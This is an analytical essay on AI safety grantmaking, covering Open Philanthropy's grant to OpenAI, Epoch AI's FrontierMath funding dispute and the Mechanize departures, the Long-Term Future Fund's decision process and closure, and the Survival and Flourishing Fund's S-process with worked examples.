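Open Philanthropy wrote that it would review OpenAI informally each year and in more depth after three years, before deciding whether to renew its grant. It would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, and whether the partnership was helping. The prospect of renewal gives a funder less influence when the grantee can easily find the money elsewhere.

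Suppose a grantee stands to lose G dollars a year, and replacing the money would cost it a fraction k of that sum in delay and worse terms. It will accept a condition from the funder only if complying costs it less than kG. With G at $10 million and k at 0.4, the funder can ask for something that costs the grantee up to $4 million a year. If many investors want to fund the grantee and k falls to 0.02, the limit falls to $200,000. Open Philanthropy had said it was comfortable with the size of its grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money, which also meant that k was never very high.

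Open Philanthropy's leverage over OpenAI soon fell further. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board still controlled the new company, so Karnofsky's seat on the board formally carried as much power as before. But in July Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times Open Philanthropy's whole grant, and after that OpenAI had little need for another $10 million a year from a foundation.

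The three years of funding ended in 2020. Around the end of that year, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, with several former colleagues. Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela, left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had said that Karnofsky himself would join the board and had not mentioned any right to choose his successor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year. Some observers suspect that Karnofsky recommended her, but even if he did, she did not represent Open Philanthropy.

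In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. The other four, including Toner, all had to vote together to form a majority, so a single seat had more formal power than ever before.

The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. The directors had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not keep it running without its staff or its main investor. Altman returned, and Toner and two of the others who had voted against him left the board.

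OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. Open Philanthropy had no formal part in the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions with OpenAI.

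### Was it a mistake?

Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculating that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously an endorsement. Open Philanthropy's backing would tell people worried about AI risk that they could support OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had worried about what other donors would read into its much smaller grant to MIRI, and it had at least as much reason to worry about what they would read into a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

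Later critics in effective altruism worried more that the grant had helped OpenAI advance faster. If it did, they said, it also left less time to make AI safe and may have helped start a race between companies.

Some months before the attempt to dismiss Altman, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but he did not accept that OpenAI had harmed the world overall, and he thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He said much of the grant's purpose was to have a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He also said he expected nine in ten of his bets to "fail embarrassingly", as hits-based giving allows.

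Other defenders say the money was too small to matter. OpenAI's backers had announced $1 billion in pledges when it launched in 2015. One defender reviewed correspondence from the time, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier. If so, Open Philanthropy may even have slowed OpenAI down a little.

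A critic answered by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the result that attracts the big investors. If OpenAI would otherwise have had $30 million, another $30 million would have raised its chance of such a result from 26% to 45%. If it would otherwise have had $500 million, the same sum would have raised the chance only from 99.3% to 99.5%. The effect of the extra $30 million therefore depends on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could actually have obtained. The defender thought the comparison was wrong anyway, because investors had backed other AI laboratories on the basis of a good story and much smaller results.

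Open Philanthropy's grant may have affected OpenAI more by attracting recruits than by providing money. Some people who joined OpenAI because they cared about safety might not have gone if Open Philanthropy had not been involved. One supporter of the grant thought such recruits had made powerful AI arrive six months to three years sooner, though he believed they had done more good than harm and that most would have worked there without the grant. Nobody has tested an estimate like that, and it would be hard to do.

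Open Philanthropy had reasonable grounds for the grant in 2017, and the $30 million probably made little difference to how fast OpenAI moved. The grant's terms are harder to defend. Open Philanthropy said that nearly all the special value lay in the partnership, yet the partnership depended on one man keeping his board seat, and he was about to marry into the family of an OpenAI researcher. The right to name his successor would have been worth asking for, though it would not have kept the directors from losing in 2023, since they already had the votes they needed.

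### A former grantee with money to give

The OpenAI Foundation now has far more to give away than Open Philanthropy ever gave OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expected to spend more than $1 billion across its programmes over the following year, and $25 billion in the longer run on AI resilience and health. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026), so it has had to build a grantmaking organisation very quickly.

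Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants the money for model safety to help create, among other things, independent institutions that evaluate AI models, including OpenAI's. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. A damning evaluation that took 1% off that value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, ten times the grants Zaremba described. The foundation may never pressure an evaluator, but any evaluator that needs another grant from it can work out how much a damning result could cost the foundation.

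One remedy is to let somebody else choose the grantees. In February 2026 the company, rather than its foundation, gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers, Business Today (2026) reported. OpenAI keeps more control over its Safety Fellowship, which pays outside researchers for six months and gives them technical help and access to its models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). OpenAI points out that some alignment research depends on access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. A researcher who loses a grant can look for another funder, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models.

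The foundation has also made unrestricted grants. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Applicants had to propose projects on themes such as AI literacy, but the winners could spend the money however they chose (The Hill, *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*). Although these were not AI safety grants, they show that a funder can use a proposal to choose a grantee without requiring the grantee to carry it out.

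### The benchmark that OpenAI owned

While OpenAI was becoming a funder, it was also a customer of Epoch AI. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

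More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Most of them believed the problems would stay with Epoch, according to a forum post that The Decoder cites. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's funding, and that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

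Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which is why the contributors did not hear the name. But nothing stopped Epoch from telling them that an AI company was paying. It told some of them and not others, and it was responsible for how little many of them knew about the funding.

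Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Critics replied that a company can benefit without training on them. A company that holds the answers can score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that help, while its competitors find out only how their finished models did. Some contributors had thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and would not have wanted to give one laboratory a private way to measure its progress.

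The 50 withheld solutions offer some protection, because o3 should do worse on those problems if OpenAI tuned it to the other 250. But 50 problems allow only a rough check. If a model's true score is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With the sampling error in the larger set included, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before anyone could be fairly confident that the difference was real. Epoch could catch gross cheating this way, but probably not a modest advantage.

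OpenAI got all these rights by signing a contract as a buyer. Epoch has not said what it charged. One outsider, working from Epoch's job advertisements, guessed that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to produce. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $13.2 million by April 2024, nearly all of it with no stated restriction, but had no comparable claim on anything Epoch made.

This left Epoch with two funders who wanted different things. If Open Philanthropy's grants covered Epoch's office and senior staff, they may also have helped pay for OpenAI's benchmark. Epoch now says it charges companies at least as much as industry consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise them. It has also promised to tell contributors about sponsors and data access before they take part. It still works for OpenAI, which paid it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath.

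### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI models can practise jobs. Its aim was to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the reaction. The Arab Times reported that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' work at Epoch but said that automating most human labour would be "a huge loss for most humans".

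The harshest critics called the founders traitors. They said people who wanted AI to be safe had paid for the founders' research, which the founders were now using to speed AI up. Barnett denied this. He said Mechanize had its own investors and did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's datasets, benchmarks or tools. As far as he knew, no grant that paid his salary had ever mentioned slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that anyone should have to share the views of a former employer's donors forever.

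Barnett had the stronger case in that exchange, since nobody produced evidence that the founders had misused a grant. Some critics argued more carefully. They compared the case to government, where officials often have to wait before taking certain private jobs, and didn't claim that the obligation lasts for life. They also worried about the effect on groups that forecast AI progress, which need staff who disagree about the risks and share what they know. If the less worried staff leave to profit from that knowledge, funders may insist that these groups hire only people who agree with them, and colleagues may stop talking freely.

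That is a real drawback, but screening staff for the right opinions about AI risk could do more harm. AI safety donors fund Epoch partly so that people who do not share their fears will have figures they can trust. A group that screened its staff this way would soon lose that trust, and it might make worse forecasts too.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed. He said his staff held a range of views and that he tried to make Epoch's work useful to all sides. He further alarmed some critics by saying he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he wanted AI to develop faster so that people alive today could benefit. Epoch AI says that as an organisation it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, and that some of its projects may speed that progress up. Some of the anger came from people who had assumed a group with safety funding shared its funders'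 worries.

Most of the public complaints came from other people in the movement, not from Epoch's donors. Open Philanthropy granted Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, though it may have decided on the grant before the announcement. In October 2026, after a year and a half to reflect, it gave another $22.7 million under its new name, Coefficient Giving, almost as much as it had given Epoch in all the years before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026. These funders evidently thought Epoch's research was worth paying for even if some of the researchers later did things they disliked.

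### What the funders could legally have done

A grant for general support belongs to the grantee once the funder has paid it. A donor who did not reserve any rights in the agreement usually cannot sue a charity for changing course, and state attorneys general are responsible for enforcing charitable purposes. In practice, the funders therefore had only the options they had arranged in advance.

| Option | Open Philanthropy and OpenAI | Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient) and Epoch |
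|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew | Available from 2020, but investors had already replaced the money | Available throughout, and a serious threat |
| Restrict what the money is for | Not used; the grant was for general support | Used for about 7% of the money |
| Hold a board seat | Until 2021 | None announced |
| Stop staff from leaving to compete | No power to do so | No power to do so |

Refusing to renew would have hurt Epoch badly. Coefficient has provided $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, although Epoch also earns money from commissioned work. In the terms used above, Epoch's k is high, and Coefficient could probably have obtained large changes if it had wanted them, which is awkward for a group whose value lies in being independent.

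Restricting a grant, which looks like a milder option, works only if it changes what the grantee does. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $4 million of its own money on safety, and a funder gives it $3 million for safety only. The laboratory can spend the grant on safety, move $3 million of its own money to other projects, and still run the $4 million safety programme it had planned. A restricted grant of $6 million would force it to spend at least $2 million more on safety than it had planned.

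Open Philanthropy could have funded only safety research at OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI had first approached it about money for that research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. OpenAI was still small, so $10 million a year restricted to safety would probably have paid for a good deal of research that it would not otherwise have done. But Open Philanthropy would have given up its say in how OpenAI was run, which it valued more, and the research would have continued only as long as the payments did.

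Restricting a grant to a specific project would not have prevented Mechanize. In March 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch $2.7 million specifically for a public tracker of data centres. Coefficient can insist that Epoch build the tracker, but it can't stop the people who build it from leaving and using what they learned elsewhere. A funder could ask a grantee to limit staff's later jobs in their employment contracts, but California, where much of the AI industry is based, refuses to enforce most such limits. It would be easier to require grantees to publish their data and tools, so that departing staff would have no advantage over others except their own skill. However, a funder that worries about speeding up AI may not want everyone to have those tools.

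## The Long-Term Future Fund: many small grants with little follow-up

OpenAI and Epoch had offices, staff and public products, so a funder could see roughly what they were doing. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly paid individuals, many of them new to AI safety, to study or do research for a few months. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from many people and belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Their reported total, just under $35 million, is half the size of Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research.

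EA Funds took applications year-round, for $1,000 to $500,000, and offered to keep grants private. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on managers who spent most of their working time on research or running organisations. They knew the work first-hand, but had limited time to assess each application and find out what came of the grants.

### From application to vote

One manager investigated each application, adjusted the budget and often consulted people who knew the field. Other managers could then score the application, and the fund compared the scores with its bar for funding.

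The managers sometimes disagreed. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reporting on the grants from May 2023 to March 2024, describe a request for $99,330 from Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people who are new to AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it. Two other managers who looked closely doubted that it met the bar, and some worried that the group had taken on too many projects (about fifteen). The grant passed in a vote. The fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought such a project was more likely to be a big success than one everyone mildly approved of.

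Suppose three managers rate an application 5, 2 and 1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The average is 2.67, so the application passes if the bar is 2.5 and fails if it is 2.9. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 have the same average, so averaging does not by itself favour an application that one manager strongly supports. Capping scores at +5 stops one manager from deciding the outcome by exaggerating, which a member of Open Philanthropy's committee could do. But the cap also hides how much better the best applications are. In 2021 four of the fund's six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for the independent researcher John Wentworth, and the scores don't reveal whether they thought it slightly or enormously better than the next-best application.

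The fund's bar for grants moved with its bank balance, so an application's success could depend on when it was submitted. The fund raised the bar at the end of 2022, when money for the field became scarcer. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated that the fund would have refused 28% of its earlier grants from that year under the new standard. The bar peaked around September 2023 and by the spring of 2024 was back to roughly its level of early 2023.

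Bergal and colleagues also give figures for January 2022 to April 2023. In those sixteen months the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50.0% of those left after desk rejections, which it made without a full investigation. These rates imply that it rejected about a quarter of all applications at the desk. Both rates were far higher than that of grantmaking.ai, which funded 6% of its applicants in 2026. The median response took 29 days, although applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

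With that many applications, managers rarely calculated costs and benefits. One guessed that they made an explicit estimate for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with grants that only just met the bar, and asked whether spending the same money on several of those would do more good.

### Applicants whom other funders have refused

The fund let anyone apply, so adverse selection was a constant worry. Adam Gleave, one of its managers in 2021, said this was a big reason he often hesitated to fund PhDs. Most of the students the fund would want can easily get money from governments, universities or supervisors, so those who apply to the fund are disproportionately those whom these funders have rejected. Gleave nonetheless recommended $250,000 for one student. The student had received five offers of a place but was ineligible for most of the usual funding in Britain,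 so his lack of funding was poor evidence against him.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of the people looking for money would do good work, and a first funder accepts 80% of those and 30% of the others. Only 22% of the people it rejects would do good work. If they all apply to a second funder, that funder may not know that its applicants are much less likely to do good work than the first funder's were.

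Linchuan Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) warned other funders that there is sometimes a reason why nobody else is funding a fairly well-known project. His examples, drawn from his experience as a manager of the fund, were projects that looked good at first but that the fund then refused, often because of surprising private information. He anonymised them heavily, so they show that the problem exists but are little help in judging how common it is.

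In *Select examples of adverse selection*, Zhang also explains why the fund rarely passed on what it had learned. Some of the information was confidential. Explaining a rejection took time and could make enemies, and other funders might copy judgements the fund knew were subjective. Applicants might also stay away if they thought the fund would share its criticisms. Other funders often didn't ask whether the fund had already refused a project, and applicants didn't always mention it. The fund turned down organisations as well as individuals, including the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The fund's reasons for silence make sense from its point of view, but they allow a bad applicant to go from funder to funder without the next one knowing about earlier refusals.

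One reply, from Manifund's side, was that early funders should worry less about making bad grants than about missing a great one, as start-up investors do. That is right if a failed grant loses only the money. But a grantee can also mistreat people or spread dangerous information, and the start-up investor's reasoning doesn't account for such harm.

A funder's best protection is to ask people who have seen the applicant at work. If a referee would praise 80% of the good applicants in the example and 30% of the others, one favourable reference raises the chance that an applicant is good from 22% to 43%, and a second raises it to 67%. The fund did this when a biosecurity researcher asked for a $17,000 top-up. Zhang got frank feedback from an academic in the field and checked the reasoning with a second researcher outside academia. Both were positive, although Zhang said he had to defer to them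 more than he would have liked.

The second reference is worth that much only if it is independent of the first, which is hard to ensure in a small field. References also favour applicants who already know the right people. In the spring 2019 round, one manager recommended an independent researcher with whom he had co-founded a software company. He disclosed the connection and surely knew more about the applicant than he could have learned from a form. But an equally talented stranger had no such advocate.

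Sometimes the fund relied almost entirely on references. Oliver Habryka, another manager, recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, although he had not studied her mathematical approach to alignment closely and had not found anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on positive references and the quality of her comments elsewhere. MIRI paid the other half of her stipend.

Previous grants gave the fund better information. It had supported Alexander Turner's alignment research since 2019, with about $30,000 a year from 2020 to 2022, before it approved $220,000 in 2023. Habryka still disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but Turner had got more out of them than Habryka expected. A small first grant works partly as a trial if someone reviews the results.

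### What became of the grants

Outsiders had little information with which to judge the grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked into the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, because all of their grantees had had about two years or more to produce something. The fund's first two rounds had gone mostly to established organisations, but by November 2018 it had begun to make more grants and take more risks.

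Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He searched briefly for the other 23 on Google, the forum LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged each grant by what he found. He worked mostly alone and aimed for 80% of the value of an evaluation in 20% of the time.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
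| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six of the obscure ones did too, the share would be 74%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%, without saying how he counted. He found it disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

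The table can't settle that, because its categories don't show how large the successes were. Sempere also judged each grant against what he thought people had expected of it, so a long shot that achieved little might count as having gone as expected. Written targets from the time of each grant would have been a firmer standard.

Sempere published two of his assessments in full. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere called this more successful than expected, but added that the outcomes that matter are probably new researchers, donors or wider changes in society, which are hard to measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's statement that the money had kept the centre open until it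 could support itself.

The six grants with little information are a reason to be careful about judging people by what they post online. Sempere was at first inclined to treat the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, the grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. A funder that acts on that finding will choose more grantees who succeed, but it will also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

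Sempere kept his detailed grant-by-grant version private. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He thought most grantees had taken a worthwhile risk in good faith, and that a public verdict could hurt those who had failed. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to a private person. These are good reasons, but keeping the evaluation private meant donors couldn't use it to learn which managers or kinds of grant had done well.

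It also covers only about 3% of the grants the fund ever made, from a period when the fund was quite different. A fund manager later agreed that the fund needed more public evaluation of its past grants. He said it had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results, without saying what was wrong with them, and was looking for a better approach. The fund did collect progress reports from grantees, and its informal internal checks suggested that grants for learning new skills were often useful. In 2023 it had no public data on how many of those grantees went on to work in the field, although that is one of the easier things to find out.

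Privacy also made outside checks harder. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. The fund allowed this for personal reasons and for dangerous research topics, but Zhang came to suspect that some people asked for privacy only because public funding can be annoying. When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund operated.

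The small size of the grants partly explains why there was so little follow-up. If a careful evaluation takes $5,000 worth of somebody's time, it costs 13% of an average grant. But the fund could have evaluated a random tenth of its 327 grants for about $165,000, a little over 1% of what it paid out, and estimated the share of successes to within about 17 percentage points. That estimate would have been too rough to rank individual managers but good enough to tell whether most grants had come to nothing.

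A check after one year would still miss some of the benefits. In March 2023 the fund gave Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months of research, and by 2026 he was one of the two grantmakers behind Coefficient's grant to Redwood. He might well have become a grantmaker without the fund's money, and searching online would not show whether he needed it.

### Living from one grant to the next

Small grants limit how much a funder can lose on one person, but they also make that person's income less secure. In November 2022 the fund made thirteen grants with a stated length. Four were for a year, five were for six months, and four were for three or four months.

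A researcher on a six-month grant who wants no gap in income has to apply again after about four months, when there may be little to report. If the fund renews four grants in five, a researcher starting on six-month grants has a 51% chance of being funded for two years without a break, compared with 80% on one-year grants. Shorter grants give the fund more chances to stop paying, but they also encourage researchers to choose projects that will look good quickly.

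A median response time of 29 days is fast for philanthropy, but one person who had applied at the end of April 2023 wrote that the fund had sent neither a decision nor an explanation, despite their two emails over four months. A manager apologised for missing the emails. EA Funds now acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safe job that does less good. Applicants with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first, so slow answers make adverse selection worse.

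In the summer of 2023 the fund ran short of money. It was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July. It temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar, and those applicants had no date for an answer. At least one applicant said they had not known about the policy and suspected that their application was among those on hold.

Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. The two organisations were trying to separate so that grantees would have a second funder with its own views. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. But independence made the fund rely on donations that rose and fell, and it passed that uncertainty on to researchers, who were less able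 to absorb it than a foundation. Later, for a time, the fund could not make grants that ran past 31 August 2025.

Pay was another source of tension. A common rule was to offer about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry. Habryka wanted stipends high enough to keep talented people from leaving for industry, but low enough to put off those who saw a grant as a salary without a boss. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance and administration. Under the 70% rule, somebody who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000. By Habryka's estimate, that is worth about as much to a self-employed grantee as a salary of $75,000 to $88,000 is to an employee.

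The discount discourages people who want only money if the fund knows what they could earn. Suppose it overestimates an applicant who could earn only $90,000 and offers them $105,000 too. Accepting the grant would then mean a $45,000 pay cut for the strong researcher and a $15,000 raise for the weak one.

### Closing the fund

The fund spent late 2026 winding down. Its managers wanted to step back, and they chose to close it because they believed donors had trusted them personally with the decisions. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do, and that many more funders now make small grants in AI safety than in 2017.

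He also describes a conflict with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these created legal and reputational risks for the Centre. He limited which grants he would consider so that they fit the Centre's operations. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but donors would have had trouble seeing how it affected the use of their money.

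About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform for joint grantmaking. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds with new staff. Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the old fund's money because Habryka was on both sides of the transfer. One commenter pointed out that a larger conflict of interest remains, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

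According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi 2026), applications to that round closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due by about 23 October. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided the round's grants. Applicants who had let the old fund share their applications did not have to reapply.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and recommended it. It won't extend that recommendation to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because the successor has a new team and a different scope. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027 (Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026)).

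The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and will typically make grants below $150,000. EA Funds promises applicants faster and more reliable answers, though it has not yet committed to a number of days. It also plans quarterly reports with impact assessments and asks donors to judge the fund by them. The first reports can show how quickly the fund replies to applicants, but most grantees will need much longer than three months to produce anything worth evaluating.

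## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining several assessors by algorithm

Open Philanthropy's committee turned several opinions of MIRI into one grant by averaging votes, so a member could gain influence by exaggerating. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019, gives each assessor a share of the budget and uses an algorithm to spend the shares in turns, so an assessor who doubles all their numbers gets no extra money to direct. Most of the fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The fund calls its donors "Funders" and its assessors "recommenders".

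### How the S-process divides the money

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the S-process with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because recommenders and donors can see in an app how the grants would change if they changed their minds.

A round begins with the choice of recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn listed candidates and picked six, partly at random, looking for varied views and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Each recommender then states how much good the next dollar given to each applicant would do, at every level of funding. In 2021 recommenders expressed this as a curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between. They could also give a value to "hold", an imaginary applicant representing money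 saved for a later round.

The algorithm takes the recommenders in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, it assigns a small amount of one recommender's money ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant that recommender would most like to give the next dollar to. It counts what the other recommenders have already given, so two recommenders who like the same applicant share the cost. The recommenders then meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

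Donors draw curves too, but theirs show how much they value letting each recommender direct another dollar. In 2021 the largest amount directed by any recommender was about twice the smallest. Donors can also change the final amounts or ignore the process. In late 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own.

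### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to give out in steps of $10,000. A theorist, a laboratory and a training course have applied. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each further $10,000 given to each applicant.

| | 1st $10,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: theorist | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: laboratory | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
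| Ana: course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben: course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives the theorist $10,000. Ben gives the laboratory $10,000. Ana now values the laboratory's second $10,000 at 8 and the theorist's at 7, so she funds the laboratory. Ben gives the laboratory a third $10,000, Ana gives the theorist a second, and Ben gives the laboratory a fourth. The theorist ends up with $20,000, the laboratory with $40,000 and the course with nothing.

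The theorist needs only Ana's support. Even if Ben thinks the theorist's work is useless or dangerous, the theorist gets the same amount unless Ben changes Ana's mind. The laboratory needs both recommenders because its $40,000 is more than either has to spend. The course gets nothing, although both rate it fairly highly, because neither rates it highest when their turn comes. If the fund averaged their values and spent the $60,000 accordingly, the laboratory would still get $40,000, but the course and the theorist would get $10,000 each. If Tallinn trusted only Ben and gave him the whole $60,000, the laboratory would get $50,000, the course $10,000 and the theorist nothing.

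Ana can still gain by lying. If she claims the laboratory is worthless to her, Ben has to pay for it alone, and she can spend her third $10,000 on the course. The value of the outcome rises from 44 to 46 by her true values and falls from 34 to 33 by Ben's. Ben might well notice the lie, though, if Ana had praised the laboratory in a meeting.

### When one enthusiast is enough

The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Like the Long-Term Future Fund's leaning, this suits hits-based giving but makes funding bad projects more likely. Suppose each recommender has a 10% chance of being excited about an unusual good project and a 3% chance of being excited about a harmful one. With twelve recommenders who judge independently, the chance that at least one is excited is 72% for the good project and 31% for the harmful one. Adding recommenders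 finds more of the good projects, but it increases the chance of funding harmful ones proportionally more. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

A recommender who opposed a grant could once keep it off the public list, though the grant still went ahead. The six recommenders in the second round of 2021 unanimously gave up this right, partly because not using it would have looked like an endorsement. Recommenders can now publicly disown a grant, and the fund marks such grants with an asterisk. In 2025 at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stood.

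That year the fund also added a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and it helps applicants like the course in the example. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender. MIRI, by contrast, got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from three of the twelve recommenders. One of the other nine was Nate Soares, who had defended MIRI's papers in 2016. The 2021 rules barred recommenders from funding groups where they had a conflict of interest, but this does little harm to an applicant if another recommender is keen.

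### Budgets that grow

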